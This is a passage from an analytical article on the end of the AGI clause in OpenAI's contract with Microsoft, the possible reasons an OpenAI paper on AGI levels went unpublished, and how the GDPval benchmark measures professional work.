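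The announcement never mentions AGI, so the reports that the clause had ended were inferences from the announcement's wording. Willison wrote the same day that, as far as he could tell, the phrase about technology progress meant the clause was dead. He noted that The Verge had reached the same conclusion under the headline *The AGI clause is dead*.

The inference is a good one. Of the four rights that AGI would have changed under the October agreement, two no longer existed, because Microsoft had given up exclusivity in the licence and on Azure. The third, the revenue share, no longer depended on technological progress. The April announcement doesn't mention the fourth, Microsoft's research rights. An amendment normally leaves in force whatever it does not change, so Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research methods may still end when a panel verifies AGI, or in 2030. If so, that part of the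 clause survives, but it has no known effect on what Microsoft can sell or what OpenAI pays.

OpenAI got much of what a verified declaration would have brought it without declaring anything. Microsoft gave up exclusivity, and OpenAI got a limit on its payments in place of the chance to end them early. In return, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue and no longer had to worry that a panel of experts might cut off its income. Brockman's remark in September 2026 that "we're there" had no evident effect on the contract, though the same opinion from OpenAI's board a year earlier might have started a lawsuit.

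Microsoft has used its freedom to compete. By June 2026 it had set out to prove that it could achieve superintelligence on its own, as Dellinger (2026) reported in *Microsoft's AI Chief Insists He's Not Posting Thirst Traps on Main*. It still earns revenue from OpenAI. In its annual report for the year to June 2026, Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI, including the revenue share, according to Prior (2026) in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*. At the end of that year, OpenAI owed Microsoft $6 billion in unpaid bills. The $24.1 billion is far more than the $9.5 billion Wetter testified to for the whole relationship, so the two figures must cover different periods or different kinds of revenue.

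## Why the paper was not published

WIRED's account of the drafting covers the second half of 2024. One of the coauthors gave an internal presentation in July, the same month OpenAI showed its staff the 2024 stages. WIRED saw a version from September, and the copy-editing and the visuals for the blog post followed late in the year. Companies don't usually pay for editing and artwork for a paper they have decided to shelve, so the objection that stopped this one probably came late, or nobody with the power to stop the paper acted on it until then.

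### The three explanations

Colleagues inside the company reportedly cited the Microsoft partnership as one reason to wait. There may have been others, and the reasons people gave may not be what decided the matter.

Along with the denial, OpenAI spokesperson McCallum gave a different explanation, saying that this was not a scientific paper and that OpenAI was concentrating on "empirical methods" for evaluating progress. That is roughly consistent with the source's complaint about the paper's technical standards, which is believable, since even the two public levels use different measures. But OpenAI publishes many things that are not science, including its charter, so while the paper's unscientific character would be a good reason to keep it out of a journal, it is a weaker reason to cancel a blog post.

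McCallum denied that OpenAI had held the ideas back to protect its partnership with Microsoft. According to WIRED's sources, the paper could have made it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI. That would have weakened OpenAI's bargaining position and helped Microsoft. Holding the paper back for that reason would have protected OpenAI against Microsoft rather than protecting the partnership, so McCallum's statement could be true even if the contract mattered a great deal. However, the wording of the denial may simply reflect the reporter's question, and McCallum may have meant to deny any connection with Microsoft.

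All three accounts could be partly true. A paper with technical weaknesses is easy to postpone when publishing it also carries a commercial risk, and a manager who had heard both objections did not need to decide which was enough on its own. The late editing doesn't show which objection mattered more, because a technical reviewer from another team and a company lawyer would both be likely to read the paper near the end.

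The timing of the talks slightly supports the contract account. Counting back from October 2025, when they ended, puts their start at about the time the copy editor was at work. But if this was the paper Brundage hoped to publish, it lost its main supporters when he left in October 2024 and his team was broken up, just when it needed someone to push for publication. It might have stalled without any decisive objection.

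### How a scale could complicate a declaration

WIRED reported only that the paper contained specific claims about future AI capabilities that could have complicated a declaration of AGI. The three routes described here are a reconstruction based on the contract and the public parts of the draft, and nobody at OpenAI has confirmed any of them.

OpenAI may have withheld the paper because Microsoft could have quoted OpenAI's rating of its own models. If OpenAI had rated them at Level 1 of 5 in the paper, as it did when it showed its staff the 2024 stages, a declaration of AGI in mid-2025 based on a coding agent would have looked very sudden. But public models can now complete some tasks that take people 27 hours, so a Level 1 rating from 2024 would be no argument against a declaration today.

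The upper levels would have been a problem for longer. If OpenAI's board had declared AGI when its best system was at Level 3, Microsoft could have asked how that system already outperformed humans at most economically valuable work when OpenAI's own researchers had described two higher levels of general ability. OpenAI could have replied that the paper deliberately left AGI undefined, so AGI did not require any particular level. But readers tend to assign AGI a level even when a scale does not. After the press obtained the 2024 stages, The Decoder took AGI in the charter's sense to be level 5, although OpenAI had not put AGI anywhere on the scale. A judge might have made a similar inference from the paper.

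The draft deliberately left AGI undefined, which could also have caused trouble because the contract required a yes-or-no decision on whether AGI had been achieved. If OpenAI's researchers had published their view that the term was too vague and too binary to be useful, Microsoft could have argued that any finding by OpenAI's board was arbitrary. Nadella was already close to that position. In February 2025 he called it "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for a company to award itself an AGI milestone. Slashdot's *What is AGI?* quoted the remark next to a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's executives believed they were close to declaring AGI.

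### What the paper would have added

Much of this was already public. By late 2024 the press had reported the five stages, and Altman had complained that AGI was an overloaded word. As enlightenedspectator pointed out on Substack, Altman had also defined AGI differently from the charter. In February 2023 he wrote of "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", while the charter's test is doing most valuable work.

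In March 2025, while the AGI clause was in force, OpenAI went further and published a blog post that, according to The Decoder, explicitly gave up the idea of AGI as a single, definable milestone. OpenAI now attributed its 2019 decision to hold back the full version of GPT-2, an early text-writing model, to "outsized caution" that came from expecting AGI as a sudden breakthrough. The Decoder reported that Brundage disputed that history and argued that the gradual release of GPT-2 was already an example of the step-by-step approach OpenAI was now recommending.

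So OpenAI was willing to say publicly that AGI was not a clear threshold, even though it had a contract that treated AGI as one. This makes the deliberate lack of an AGI definition in the draft an unlikely reason for withholding it, at least by the spring of 2025.

The paper would have added definitions that outsiders could test, such as whether a model does work that takes a trained expert an hour. The 2024 document's "systems that can take actions" commits OpenAI to almost nothing. The paper would also have been harder to disown, because OpenAI had called the stages a work in progress, while a copy-edited paper with its own blog post would have looked like the company's settled view. The case for a contractual motive therefore rests mainly on the upper levels. Microsoft could have made good use of Levels 3 to 5 if they were as concrete as Level 2, but if they were as loose as "Organizations",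 the paper would have given it little that it didn't already have.

### Retellings that go too far

Some accounts of the WIRED story are more definite than the story itself. TBPN Digest's *WIRED's Kylie Robison on the OpenAI AGI paper suppression* (2025), a summary of an interview with the reporter, says that OpenAI suppressed a paper "defining AGI" because of the Microsoft talks. The draft deliberately left AGI undefined, and the sources gave Microsoft as one reason among others. No one has established that OpenAI suppressed the paper, since the company denied it and one source blamed the paper's quality.

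TMCnet reported a fear inside OpenAI that publishing the framework "could unintentionally trigger the AGI clause". WIRED described the opposite concern, that the paper would make it harder to declare AGI. TMCnet's account is also wrong about the contract, under which the clause was triggered by a formal determination, not a research paper. The same article describes a debate between staff who wanted peer review and others who feared geopolitical consequences. It cites no source for this debate, and it carries a notice that AI may have helped produce the text.

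### After the clause ended

The AGI clause may not have been the only obstacle. It lost its commercial effect in April 2026, but OpenAI does not appear to have published the paper, or a successor with defined levels, since then.

This is only weak evidence against the contract being the sole reason. By April 2026 the paper was at least 18 months old. The best models had long passed the public part of Level 2, and some of the draft's predictions about jobs, schools and politics must have been out of date. OpenAI would have had little reason to publish it by then, whatever had stopped it in 2024.

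OpenAI's later research is more informative, because McCallum had said what the company preferred to do instead.

### GDPval

On 25 September 2025, three months after the WIRED story, OpenAI released GDPval, a test of how well AI models do professional work, named after gross domestic product. In Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025), Tejal Patwardhan, who led the work, called it "a key way for us to measure progress towards our goal of AGI". It is the clearest example of the "empirical methods" McCallum had mentioned.

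*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, it selected the five largest occupations by total pay among those done mainly on a computer, for a total of 44 after some adjustment. People with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Each task takes an expert seven hours on average.

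For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared a model's work with a human expert's without being told which was which. The blinding was imperfect, partly because xAI's model Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Claude Opus 4.1, made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, did best, with graders rating its work as good as the expert's or better 47.6% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5 came second.

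The single percentage combines very different results. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 beat the human 14% of the time on tasks that called for plain text, and GPT-5 did so 22% of the time, while Claude won 48% of the time on PowerPoint presentations. Graders also disagreed with one another in 29% of cases. The tasks are easier than real jobs in one important respect, because the instructions contain everything the model needs. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) gives the example of a lawyer who has to talk to a client before deciding that a brief is the right approach. GDPval does not test that decision, or the redrafting after the client objects.

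Like the draft paper's Level 2, GDPval compares models with trained experts and records how long the experts take. Unlike the paper, it has no levels, no predictions and no score that would count as AGI. OpenAI kept the part of the project that could be measured and dropped the part that, according to the sources, could have constrained the company. This fits both explanations, since researchers who thought the draft was unscientific and a lawyer worried about the contract would both have wanted this replacement.

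GDPval's publication date is better evidence, and it favours OpenAI. The AGI clause was still in force, and the new agreement with Microsoft was a month away. GDPval's subtitle refers to "economically valuable tasks", which is very close to the contract's definition of AGI, and OpenAI's best model usually fell short of the human experts on those tasks. Microsoft could have cited that result to dispute any declaration of AGI that autumn. A company determined to publish nothing of that kind would have waited. By late September, however, the talks were nearly over, so OpenAI had less to lose than in late 2024.

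### GDPval and the "AGI era"

OpenAI had an obvious chance to use GDPval when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to Franzen's *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026), the company told reporters that the model probably marked the onset of AGI, and Brockman ended a closed press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". By then, no payment to Microsoft was known to depend on whether OpenAI had reached AGI.

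OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, led with other results, including 98% on the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark, 100% on a test of hacking ability, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract puzzles. In late October, EconoTimes (2026) noted that OpenAI had reported no GDPval result for the model. It also found that the puzzle score fell to 62.7% when the organisation behind the test used its standard software. An outside firm, Artificial Analysis, includes its own version of GDPval, but only as one of nine tests in the index on which it ranks Astra.

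The result may be missing because expert grading is slow and expensive, with each comparison taking more than an hour, so its absence does not mean that Astra did badly. Some analysts also reject the test's design. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argued in *GDPx* that benchmarks should not be based on shares of GDP, because AI's first trillion dollars of revenue will come from a few sectors that can make good use of the most capable models. Their own benchmark leaves out government, real estate and insurance, and the best model scores 12% on it. They may be right about revenue, but the charter definition refers to most economically valuable work, which should be tested on a broad sample of the economy. OpenAI made its strongest public claim about AGI without a result from the test it had built to measure such work.

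### Other disputes over unpublished research

OpenAI has faced similar complaints about research with no evident connection to the AGI clause. In December 2025 WIRED reported, citing four sources, that the company had become "more guarded" about publishing work on AI's economic harms. At least two members of its economic research team had left over this, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. One was Tom Cunningham, who moved to METR. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) dates Cunningham's departure to September. OpenAI published GDPval that same month and included Cunningham among the people it thanked for their help.

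Before leaving, Cunningham warned colleagues that the team was tilting towards advocacy, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Scrutiny Over Economic Research as Departures Highlight Publishing Limits*. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, responded in a memo that OpenAI should build solutions as well as identify problems. CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025) reproduced the company's public reply, which said that it had only expanded the team's scope. Both sides accept that the team's work had changed, but they disagree about whether the change sidelined unwelcome findings.

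In a later report, anonymous sources alleged that Chris Lehane, who leads OpenAI's lobbying, had killed or sidelined studies on subjects including AI's environmental impact and the gender gap in ChatGPT use. Saunders noted in *AI Politics 13* that this was the report's only claim without a named source.

OpenAI still publishes economic research, and some of it is unflattering. In August 2026 it released figures showing no correlation between companies' use of AI and their revenue per employee, although Fortune (2026) described the finding as buried in the report. An OpenAI study of job losses, which Morningstar covered, put 18% of US jobs at relatively higher risk in the near term. That study is harder to count as evidence of openness, because the company's economists offered the figure as a correction to gloomier forecasts.

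These disputes make it easier to believe that commercial considerations could delay a paper at OpenAI. They also make the Microsoft contract less necessary as an explanation. The draft contained predictions about how AI would affect jobs and politics, and a company nervous about those subjects might have hesitated to publish them even if its contract with Microsoft had never mentioned AGI.
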